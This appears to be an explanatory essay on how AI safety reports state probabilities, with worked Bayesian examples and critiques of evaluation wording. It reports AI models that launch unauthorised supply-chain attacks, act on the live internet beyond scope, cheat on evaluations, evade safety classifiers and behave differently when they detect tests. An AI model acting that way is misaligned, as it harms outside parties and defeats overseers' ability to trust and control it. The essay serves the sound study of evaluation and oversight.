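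They also show that if perfection is impossible, clean tests eventually reduce worst-case confidence. The same happens here if the safe agent has a violation rate of 1 in 100,000 instead of zero. The posterior probability that the agent meets the requirement then peaks at 97.8% after about 800 clean tests, and falls to 94% after 100,000 and 69% after 300,000. An agent with that violation rate would probably have slipped at least once in 300,000 tests, whereas a test-safe agent would pass any number of them.

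Ten clean replies to real emails bring the averaged prediction below the limit, which unlimited tests can't do. This is because test-safe gives those replies a probability of only 0.8^10, or 0.107, so its weight falls to 0.2%. A person could check each reply before it goes out, so that a violation would do no harm. This works only if the checker would notice a violation and the agent behaves as it would without a checker. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to make test conditions reflect real use as far as practical, and the last row shows how much that can matter.

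The stricter limit changes none of the probabilities, though the averaged prediction is now 44 times the limit instead of four. The probabilities stay the same because the list has no rates between zero and 1%, which is a reason to be wary of the list. Suppose the assessor splits the 0.90 on safe into 0.60 for "never" and 0.30 for "1 in 2,000 replies". Tightening the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 then cuts the posterior mass within the limit from 97% to 68%. The split hardly changes the prediction for the next reply, which is now 0.47%, but it raises the chance of at least one violation in the pilot from 2.6% to 14%. A short list of rates can therefore give a reasonable prediction for a single reply but a poor one for a thousand replies.

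The 97.4% also depends heavily on the prior weight of 0.90. The tests alone are weak evidence that the agent is below the limit, because an agent with a violation rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass all 300 tests 74% of the time. A colleague who trusted the tests completely, but thought every violation rate equally likely beforehand, would be only 26% sure that the agent meets the requirement. He would put the chance of a violation at 0.33% for the next reply and 77% for the pilot. Only his figure for the next reply is close to the first assessor's.

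A single violation in the tests would rule out both safe and test-safe, leaving all the weight on leaky. If the developers then fixed the fault and the agent passed 300 new tests, the report should still give the number of tests and violations before the fix as well as after it. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, one failure raises the number of demands needed for the same claim from 4,602 to 9,229.

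### Leaving room for an unlisted model

All these figures assume that one of the three candidates is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is always conditional on the argument behind it being sound. Let s be the probability that the argument is sound, c the calculated risk, and d the risk if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then

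$$s\,c+(1-s)\,d$$

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed. The reader's probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose that, after seeing the tests, the assessor assigns a 5% probability to the agent being unlike any of her candidates. The other 95% contributes 0.95 × 0.974, or 92.5%, to the probability that the agent meets the requirement. An unlisted kind of agent might or might not meet it, so the total lies between 92.5% and 97.5%. The listed candidates contribute 0.42% to the probability that the next reply is a violation, so that total lies between 0.42% and 5.4%. If she thought that an unlisted kind of agent would violate in 10% of replies on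 average, the total would be 0.92%, about double the original figure.

She can't calculate the 5% with Bayes' rule, because "something else" gives no definite probability to 300 clean tests. Ord and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar arguments have failed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Neither figure measures how often assessors overlook a way for an AI agent to misbehave, so the 5% remains a judgement and she should report it as one.

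### Published guidance on wording

AI evaluators have some guidance on reporting statistical error, but less on reporting doubts about which model is right. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks from AI models, requires a measure of statistical error, such as a confidence interval or standard error, and for full credit the number of runs. The usual standard error for zero violations in 300 tests is zero, so it doesn't show how uncertain the violation rate is. A one-sided 95% confidence limit on that rate is about 1%, which shows that the tests are too few to establish a rate below 0.1%. But this limit applies to test conditions, so it doesn't cover test-safe.

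The International Network's guidance covers neither the interpretation of results nor *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may conflate different notions of performance. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) looked at 28 sets of results from evaluations of AI in hiring and found no measure of variability in 21 of them. It also found no reporting standard for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.

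Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) offer more useful advice in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which advises the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) on how to keep experts' uncertainty separate from the rate they are uncertain about. They recommend expressing the experts' belief as "% certain" and the rate as a frequency. In their example, a panel is 90% certain that a virus would affect at most 3 in 10,000 sheep. They prefer "certain" to "confident" because "confidence interval" has a technical meaning.

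Other rules of theirs apply directly to the email agent:

- State the event, population and period, and any conditions or assumptions.
- Give no more significant figures than the evidence justifies, usually one or two.
- Avoid "about" and "up to", which people interpret differently.
- Don't write "5% certain" for something that probably won't happen.
- When giving the probability of exceeding a limit, consider adding the probability of exceeding some multiple of it, so that readers don't fix on one value.

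The last rule matters here because nearly all the remaining doubt is about a rate 200 times the limit.

The prediction for the next reply combines both kinds of uncertainty, so it fits neither form well. Written as "4 in 1,000", it would look like the agent's measured rate, so a percentage described as the assessor's own probability is safer. EFSA likewise tells assessors to state clearly what a probability refers to.

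*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) includes a sample statement in which an assessor is 80% confident that a robot won't have any catastrophic failure in a particular unsafe state. This means the robot is 80% likely to be free of such failures altogether, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the robot has a 20% chance of failure each time it is in that state. The paper's other sample is clearer because the assessor is 90% confident that the *probability* of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

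EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* calls for a clear description of every source of uncertainty that the assessors could not quantify, alongside the overall result for those they could. *Don't know, can't know* (2011) divides uncertainty into five levels. Three are inside the model: the event, the parameters and the choice of model. The other two are inadequacies that the assessors acknowledge and those they don't know about. The email assessor's 5% has to cover both kinds of inadequacy.

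### The sentences to publish

The middle column below follows these rules. Hart and colleagues found little research on how well people understand probabilities that express a belief, so she should try the wording on a few readers first.

| What to report | Sentence to publish | Faulty sentence, and what it would lead a reader to believe |
|---|---|---|
| The property and its conditions of use | "We assessed whether this version of the agent discloses one customer's data to another in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies to real support emails. It made no disclosures in 300 tests with made-up emails." | "The agent passed all 300 privacy tests." The reader would think that the tests establish how it behaves with real emails. |
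| The candidates | "We considered three possibilities: it never discloses data; it does so in 1 in 100 replies; or it never does so in tests but does in 1 in 5 real replies. Before testing, we gave these probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%." | "Our Bayesian analysis accounts for uncertainty about the agent." The reader would think that the analysis covered every kind of failure and that the data alone determined the result. |
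| The posterior mass | "If one of these possibilities is right, we are 97% certain that the agent meets the limit. There is a 2% probability that it discloses data in 1 in 5 real replies." | "The agent is 97% safe." The reader would expect 3 unsafe replies in every 100. |
| The next run | "On the same assumption, our probability that the next real reply discloses data is 0.4%. This averages over the three possibilities and is not a measured rate." | "The agent discloses data in 0.4% of replies." The reader would expect 4 disclosures per 1,000 replies and conclude that the agent certainly breaks the limit. |
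| The planned period | "On the same assumption, our probability of at least one disclosure in the 1,000-reply pilot is 2.6%. If one occurs, many more will probably follow." | "At 0.4% per reply, a disclosure during the pilot is almost certain." The reader would cancel the pilot, or dismiss a clean one as luck. |
| An unlisted model | "We give a 5% probability to none of the three possibilities being right. Allowing for that, our probability that the agent meets the limit is between 93% and 98%, and our probability that the next real reply discloses data is between 0.4% and 5%." | "The analysis includes all known uncertainties." The reader would take the 97% as the final figure, with no assumptions attached. |

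Hart and colleagues also advise telling readers how further data could reduce the uncertainty, without recommending an option. The assessor could add: "Assuming one of the three possibilities is right, the 97% would rise to 99% and the 0.4% would fall to 0.05% if the agent answered 10 real emails without a disclosure. A person would check each reply before it went out."

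## Judging probability claims in AI safety reports

The assessor of the email agent could choose her own wording, but readers of published reports have to work with somebody else's. When a sentence about probability is unclear, a reader can write out its possible meanings and ask what would be different if each were true. The table does this for six kinds of sentence:

| Wording | One reading | Another reading | What would differ |
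|---|---|---|---|
| "The model attacked in 29% of runs" | It attacks in about 29 of every 100 runs like these | There is a 29% chance that it is a model that attacks | Whether more runs will keep producing attacks, or probably never produce one |
| "There is a 5% chance that the model is deceptive" | The writer gives 5% to a fact about the model | 5 in 100 of its conversations are deceptive | Whether a sample of 1,000 conversations is almost certain to contain deception |
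| "The alignment risk is very low" | The model is probably well behaved | A badly behaved model could do little harm | How much the risk would rise if the model had more access |
| "The rate is 29%, give or take 4 points" | The same test would give a similar rate again | The rate in real use is between 25% and 33% | Whether a different test could give a rate far outside that range |
| "We expect a third of this work to be automated by 2030" | There is a one-third chance that all of it will be | About a third of it will be | What anyone would see in 2030 |
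| "We are 95% confident in the safety case" | The claims in it are all true with probability 95% | There is a 95% chance of no harm | Whether the figure depends on how long people use the system |

A sentence that allows both readings is ambiguous. A report is mistaken only if its text adopts the wrong reading or draws a conclusion that depends on it. By that standard, most of the sentences discussed below are at worst ambiguous, and some of their authors warn against the wrong reading. The examples show how the errors can arise, but not how common they are.

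### A rate over runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that AI models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. It then built simulations to measure how often models do this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models. Each run gave a model a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The researchers looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses.

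GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If the grading is right, the probability that Astra sometimes attacks in this simulation is 1, because a single attack is enough to show that it does. The probability is also 1 for Sol, despite its lower rate. Reading Astra's 29.2% as this probability would wrongly leave a 70.8% chance that it never attacks.

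Souly and colleagues state the result clearly, as a percentage of samples, but their overall conclusion is less clear. They write that Astra "may attempt to perform actions that result in real-world harm", which could mean that it sometimes does so or that it possibly would. The second meaning fits their evidence better, because every run was simulated. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on the first meaning, so the sentence is ambiguous rather than mistaken. A clearer version would be: "GPT-6 Astra attempted a full attack in 29% of our simulated runs. It might also attempt one in real use, but we have not estimated how probable that is."

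The 29.2% rate also applies only to the original instructions. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. Help Net Security's headline is defensible, since the original instructions also set a scope and Astra sometimes attacked even with the added line. But a reader who combined the headline with the 29.2% figure might think that Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs that included that line.

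Astra's 29.2% attack rate doesn't show how the attacks are spread over the scenarios. Astra might attack at random at that rate in every scenario, or always attack in some scenarios and never in the rest. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, so their data could show which is closer to the truth.

A rate pooled across several models may not describe any one of them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives figures for the original incident, in which researchers ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% describes that set of runs, and it would probably have been higher if more of them had used Mythos 5.

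Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, and gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first finding requires only one attempt per model, so it would be true even if each model cheated once in a thousand runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI describes a set of 100 scenarios as measuring whether a model will carry out a supply-chain attack. "Whether" suggests a single yes or no, but AISI says it wants to find out how prevalent the behaviour is, so "how often" would be clearer.

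### A belief about the model, or a share of its conversations

A deceptive model may deceive only rarely. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a 5% chance of being deceptive, and that a deceptive model would deceive in 1 in 1,000 conversations. Over a million conversations, she gives a 95% probability to no deception and a 5% probability to about 1,000 deceptive conversations, which averages to 50. A reader who mistakes the 5% for the share of conversations that are deceptive will expect 50,000.

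This reader will also misinterpret the result of a check. If somebody examines 1,000 conversations thoroughly and finds no deception, it is practically impossible that 5% of conversations are deceptive, and the reader may conclude that the assessor was far too pessimistic. But given the assessor's own beliefs, the probability that the model is deceptive has only fallen from 5% to 1.9%. If a deceptive model would wait for an opportunity that none of those conversations offered, the probability is still 5%.

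She could avoid the misreading by writing, "We think there is a 5% chance that the model has a tendency to deceive users. If it does, we expect it to deceive them in about 1 in 1,000 conversations."

The opposite mistake is to read a low rate of bad behaviour as a low probability that the model is badly disposed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That could still mean almost 100 attempts in a million outputs. It does not mean that Opus 5 has less than a 0.01% chance of being misaligned, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. Anthropic judges that the attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, and it states its conclusion about alignment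 risk separately.

Anthropic also reports that monitoring found no malicious actions and no evasion of oversight. Monitoring can count only the actions it detects, so a model that was good at evading oversight would also keep this count low. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the limits of monitoring and signs that the model recognises tests.

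A high rate of misleading statements does not show that a model has a deceptive aim. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Someone could reasonably count those conversations as misleading and still assign a low probability to the model having any plan to mislead. A report that gives a figure for "deception" therefore has to specify whether the figure is how often the model makes misleading statements or how likely it is to have a deceptive aim.

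In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI sums up its alignment tests by calling Astra "less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions meant to keep it safe and secure. "Less likely" is ambiguous here, because it could refer to a lower rate per task or to a lower probability that Astra is a model that commits violations at all. Evaluations of this kind measure rates directly, so "Astra violated restrictions in a smaller share of our evaluation tasks" would be clearer.

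### Grades in words

Words such as "low" have caused trouble in other fields. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently and the confusion contributed to the failure. It also describes how numbers did harm before the Challenger disaster, when engineers were seriously worried about a seal in cold weather but managers relied on calculated risks that understated the unknowns.

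Readers of AI reports may be unsure what a grade applies to, as well as how large a probability it stands for. Anthropic's system cards grade "alignment risk", and its risk reports explain the threats behind such grades in more detail. The Claude Opus 4.6 risk report defines its subject, "sabotage risk", as the risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. It excludes threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses the same grade and adds a comparison.

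| Model | Grade | What Anthropic is grading |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | Sabotage risk |
| Sonnet 5 | "Very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models | Alignment risk |
| Opus 5 | "Very low" | Overall alignment risk |
| Opus 5 | "Low but still not negligible" | Catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons of known types, with protections in place |

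The Opus 5 card describes the relevant threat as a heavily used AI system with access to sensitive assets and some ability to hide what it does. Such a system could take actions that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The risk therefore depends on how likely the model is to be misaligned and on how much damage it could do if it were. Here are two assessors who would give the same grade:

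| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model is misaligned | 1% | 50% |
| Probability that a misaligned model contributes to a catastrophe | 1% | 0.02% |
| Overall risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Overall risk if more access raised the second probability to 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |

A reader who takes "very low alignment risk" to mean "almost certainly aligned" is assuming that Anthropic resembles the first assessor, which the grade alone doesn't show. Someone deciding whether to give the model more access would need to know the two probabilities separately.

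The grade also covers more than one level of risk, because Sonnet 5 has it despite being riskier than its predecessors. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar verdict on that model: "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The executive summary of the Opus 5 card gives no probability or time period for this verdict. It supports the grade by comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as very low risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This is a reason to think that Opus 5 is no worse than Fable 5, but it doesn't show how low Fable 5's risk was.

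*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the reassurance in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 sometimes goes further than the evidence. One reason it gives is that the behavioural measures may not capture what they are supposed to, and another is that the model may notice when it is being tested. This dispute is harder to settle because "very low" is undefined. It could mean a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and evidence that would support the first might be nowhere near enough for the second.

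Anthropic's two grades for Opus 5, "low" for a weapons catastrophe and "very low" for one caused by misalignment, are comparable only if both refer to harm of the same size over the same period. Anthropic may believe that a weapons catastrophe is more likely, but readers can't conclude that from the grades alone. None of this shows that Anthropic is mistaken. A more informative sentence would be: "With its present access and safeguards, we give a probability below 1 in 1,000 that Opus 5's own actions will contribute significantly to a catastrophe in the next two years." Anthropic would have to replace the probability and the period with figures it could defend.

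### A narrow interval from one kind of test

If AISI's 29.2% covers all 100 of its scenarios, with five runs of each, it corresponds to 146 attacks in 500 runs. The usual 95% interval, which treats the runs as independent, is then 25% to 33%. If the scenario alone decided the outcome, the 500 runs would give only as much information as 100 independent runs, and the interval would widen to between 20% and 38%.

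Either interval describes how the rate might vary if the researchers generated more scenarios in the same way. They had an AI model write the scenarios and gave it guidance on which situations were likely to provoke the behaviour. Neither interval therefore estimates the rate in ordinary hacking tests, let alone in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they covered a limited number of scenarios and one very specific type of misbehaviour. They also note that some runs ran out of budget before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate.

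Their main worry is that Astra may act differently when it notices signs of a simulation. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes justified attacking by saying they were artificial. This suggests the attack rate could be lower in real use. But Astra also claimed to have found flaws that didn't exist, such as a 64-character string that it counted as 63, so its stated justification may not have been the cause. More of the same simulated runs would narrow the interval for the attack rate, but wouldn't show whether the rate differs in real use.

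A second test shows how little such an interval covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the scope it was given. Both tests ran without the safeguards that normally block such behaviour:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model exceeds its permitted scope | 48% | 0% |
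| AISI: the model completes an unauthorised supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite order. Sol's two figures are compatible because exceeding the permitted scope covers much more than a full attack. Astra's are harder to reconcile because an unauthorised attack clearly exceeds that scope. If OpenAI had found no breach in 500 cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate would have been 0.6%, and AISI would still have found 29.2% in its simulation. The difference must come mostly from the tasks and conditions, which the upper limit does not reflect.

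OpenAI presents the 0% as one check on its claim that Astra is its most aligned model. AISI's result counts against extending the 0% to other situations, but it doesn't show that the broader claim is false, since "most aligned" could refer to an average over many kinds of behaviour. A safer wording would be: "Astra did not exceed its scope in any case in this evaluation. We do not know how far this result extends to other tasks."

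A perfect score raises the same problem. In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An assessor who started with a uniform prior would be 95% sure after 12 successes that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is above 79%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so the assessor can't be equally sure about its success rate on other networks.

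Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations. The models' safeguards were off, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and one Windows security feature was disabled. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

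Suppose that under one candidate model, GPT-6.2 Astra can break into most networks with defences of this quality, and under another, it can break into this one only because of the router. Both models predict 12 successes in 12 runs, so running the test another thousand times wouldn't favour either, just as extra made-up emails could not distinguish the safe email agent from the test-safe one. AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network, which could distinguish the two models.

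Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also warns against the wrong reading in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the results are not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A short report could read: "GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs against one simulated network. We have not measured its success rate against other networks or human defenders."

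### An average of sudden changes

Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI will take over a certain kind of work all at once, but doesn't know when. She gives equal probability to 2028, 2032 and 2036. This is the share of the work that AI would do under each candidate, and on average:

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in 2028 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in 2032 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
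| Change in 2036 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 0% | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The average rises in steps over nearly a decade, and with more possible dates it would look like a smooth slope. The forecaster assigns probability 1 to a sudden change, but the averaged curve shows a gradual one. If she publishes only the curve, a reader may expect a third of the work to be automated by 2030 and several years to respond, although none of her candidates includes such a period.

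The figures are still right for some purposes. If a fund pays out in proportion to the work that AI takes over, its expected payment in 2030 is 33% of the maximum. But a government that arranges retraining for a third of the workers by 2030 will have planned for either too many or far too few.

The forecaster also has to update the averaged curve. If 2028 and 2029 pass with no change, that rules out one of the three dates, so the forecast for 2030 falls from 33% to zero and the one for 2034 falls from 67% to 50%. Someone who believed in a gradual rise might instead see those two years as a short delay.

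Plotting the median instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. In each year before 2032, most of the probability is on 0%, and from 2032 most of it is on 100%, so the median curve jumps from 0% to 100% in 2032, exactly matching the middle candidate. The shape is right, but a reader might think the forecaster is confident of 2032, when she gives it only one chance in three.

The Zero Energy results include a jump of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, whereas its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run that it completed. If a forecaster had known beforehand that Sol, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra would be the first model to solve the network reliably, with each equally likely, she would have predicted average success rates of 33%, 67% and 100%. Those would have been her correct probabilities for a single run of each model. But a defender who expected each model to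 succeed at those rates would have waited for a warning from a model that succeeded a third of the time, and no such model appeared.

A forecast of this sort should therefore give the candidates as well as the average: "We expect a sudden change, with a probability of one third each for 2028, 2032 and 2036. The probability that it happens by 2030 is one third." If a report gives only a curve, the reader should check whether any of the forecasts behind it has that shape.

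### Confidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on others, down to the evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, discuss one whose main claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This rests on two smaller claims, that the system would not make conventional cyberattacks easier in any realistic setting and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

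Barrett and colleagues ask how confident a decision-maker should be in such a claim. They tried two methods on a fragment of the argument with seven components. The *product* method multiplies the confidence in each component, on the assumption that they are independent. The *sum of doubts* method adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and works even if the components are related. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, both require about 99.3% confidence in every component:

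$$0.993^7\approx 0.95\qquad\qquad 1-7\times0.007\approx 0.95$$

If confidence in each component were 95%, multiplying the confidences would give 70% overall, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100% would give 65%. Barrett and colleagues suspect that 99.3% confidence would be very hard to achieve for components that involve judgements about the future, and that a complete safety case would need even higher confidence.

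Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the component probabilities with a version of the *Delphi method*, a procedure for combining expert judgements, using language models in place of human experts. They value it because other people can reproduce the result. But a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and running the procedure again adds no evidence about the AI system.

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed multiplying confidences and adding doubts in earlier work, but they no longer recommend either method for general use. Both give lower confidence at each level of the argument and take little account of its structure. Suppose that testing and a separate analysis of the code would each be enough to show that a program has no serious fault, and that an assessor has 90% confidence in each. Multiplying gives 81%, so the second line of evidence appears to lower her confidence. But if her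 doubts about the two are independent, the probability that at least one is sound is 99%.

The new method therefore treats smaller claims differently depending on whether they deal with separate circumstances or with the same circumstance in different ways. The argument must first be logically sound, and critics must have searched it for flaws. Only then do assessors assign probabilities, working upwards from the evidence. In one example, tests have covered a specified amount of a program's code. The useful conclusion is that the program contains no unreachable code, which holds only if the testers measured coverage on the final executable. An assessor who gives 0.98 to the conclusion in light of the tests, and 0.97 to that condition, has a confidence of 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95.

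The first of those numbers is a posterior probability, so it depends on a prior, as the figures for the email agent did. A safety case should report that prior too.

Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as the subjective probability that it is true. Barrett and colleagues cite this definition but then explain zero confidence as a zero probability that the argument adequately supports the claim, which is a different probability. If the developers lost all their test records, the argument would no longer support the claim, but the system might be as safe as before. The probability that every step of a sound argument holds is at most the probability that its conclusion is true, since the conclusion may be true for other reasons.

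Barrett and colleagues concede that putting a probability on a claim that already contains one can be confusing, and offer an analogy. A forecaster whose predictions of a sunny day are right 19 times in 20 says that it will be sunny tomorrow and that she is 95% confident in the forecast. They describe this confidence as a property of the forecasting process, distinct from the forecast. But in this example, the 95% is also the probability of sun tomorrow. If she had forecast a 70% chance of sun, her confidence in the forecast would be separate from the 70%, and one day's weather couldn't show whether she was right. A claim that the probability of harm is at most 1% is like the 70% forecast, so the analogy doesn't explain what it means to be confident in such a claim.

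Suppose the main claim is "the probability of a serious incident in any year is at most 1%", and the assessor is 95% confident in it. The chance of an incident next year depends on how bad things are if the claim is false:

| Chance of an incident if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Chance of an incident next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just over 1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.45% |
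| 1% | 100% | 5.95% |

The last row is the x + y − xy bound on the failure probability. The chance of no incident can therefore be anything from 94.05% to almost 100%. It need not be 95%, because harm can still occur if the claim is true and may not occur if the claim is false.

The probability of at least one incident also depends on the length of the period. In the middle row, it is about 12% over ten years if the yearly chance stays constant and the years are otherwise independent. The assessor's confidence in the claim is still 95%, because the claim is about any single year.

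Barrett and colleagues recognise that how safe we should believe a system is depends on both the strength of the safety claim and the confidence in it, but they don't specify a formula. For a claim about the chance of harm, the same bound gives a minimum probability of no harm, which is the claimed probability of no harm multiplied by the confidence in the claim. A claim of no risk at all, held with 90% confidence, guarantees a 90% chance of no harm. A claim of at most a 1% chance of harm, held with 95% confidence, guarantees about 94%, so a developer can offer more assurance by making a weaker claim with more confidence.

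Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish *external* assessment, which assigns a probability to an argument for an unconditional claim such as "the system is correct", from *internal* assessment, in which the main claim includes a probability of failure. They suggest that the two might be combined, with the probability in the claim covering chance events in the world and the external probability covering the assessor's doubts. For the case in the middle row, the report could read: "We are 95% certain that the probability of a serious incident is at most 1% a year. Allowing for our doubts, we put the probability of at least one serious incident at about 1.5% in the first year and 12% in the first ten years."
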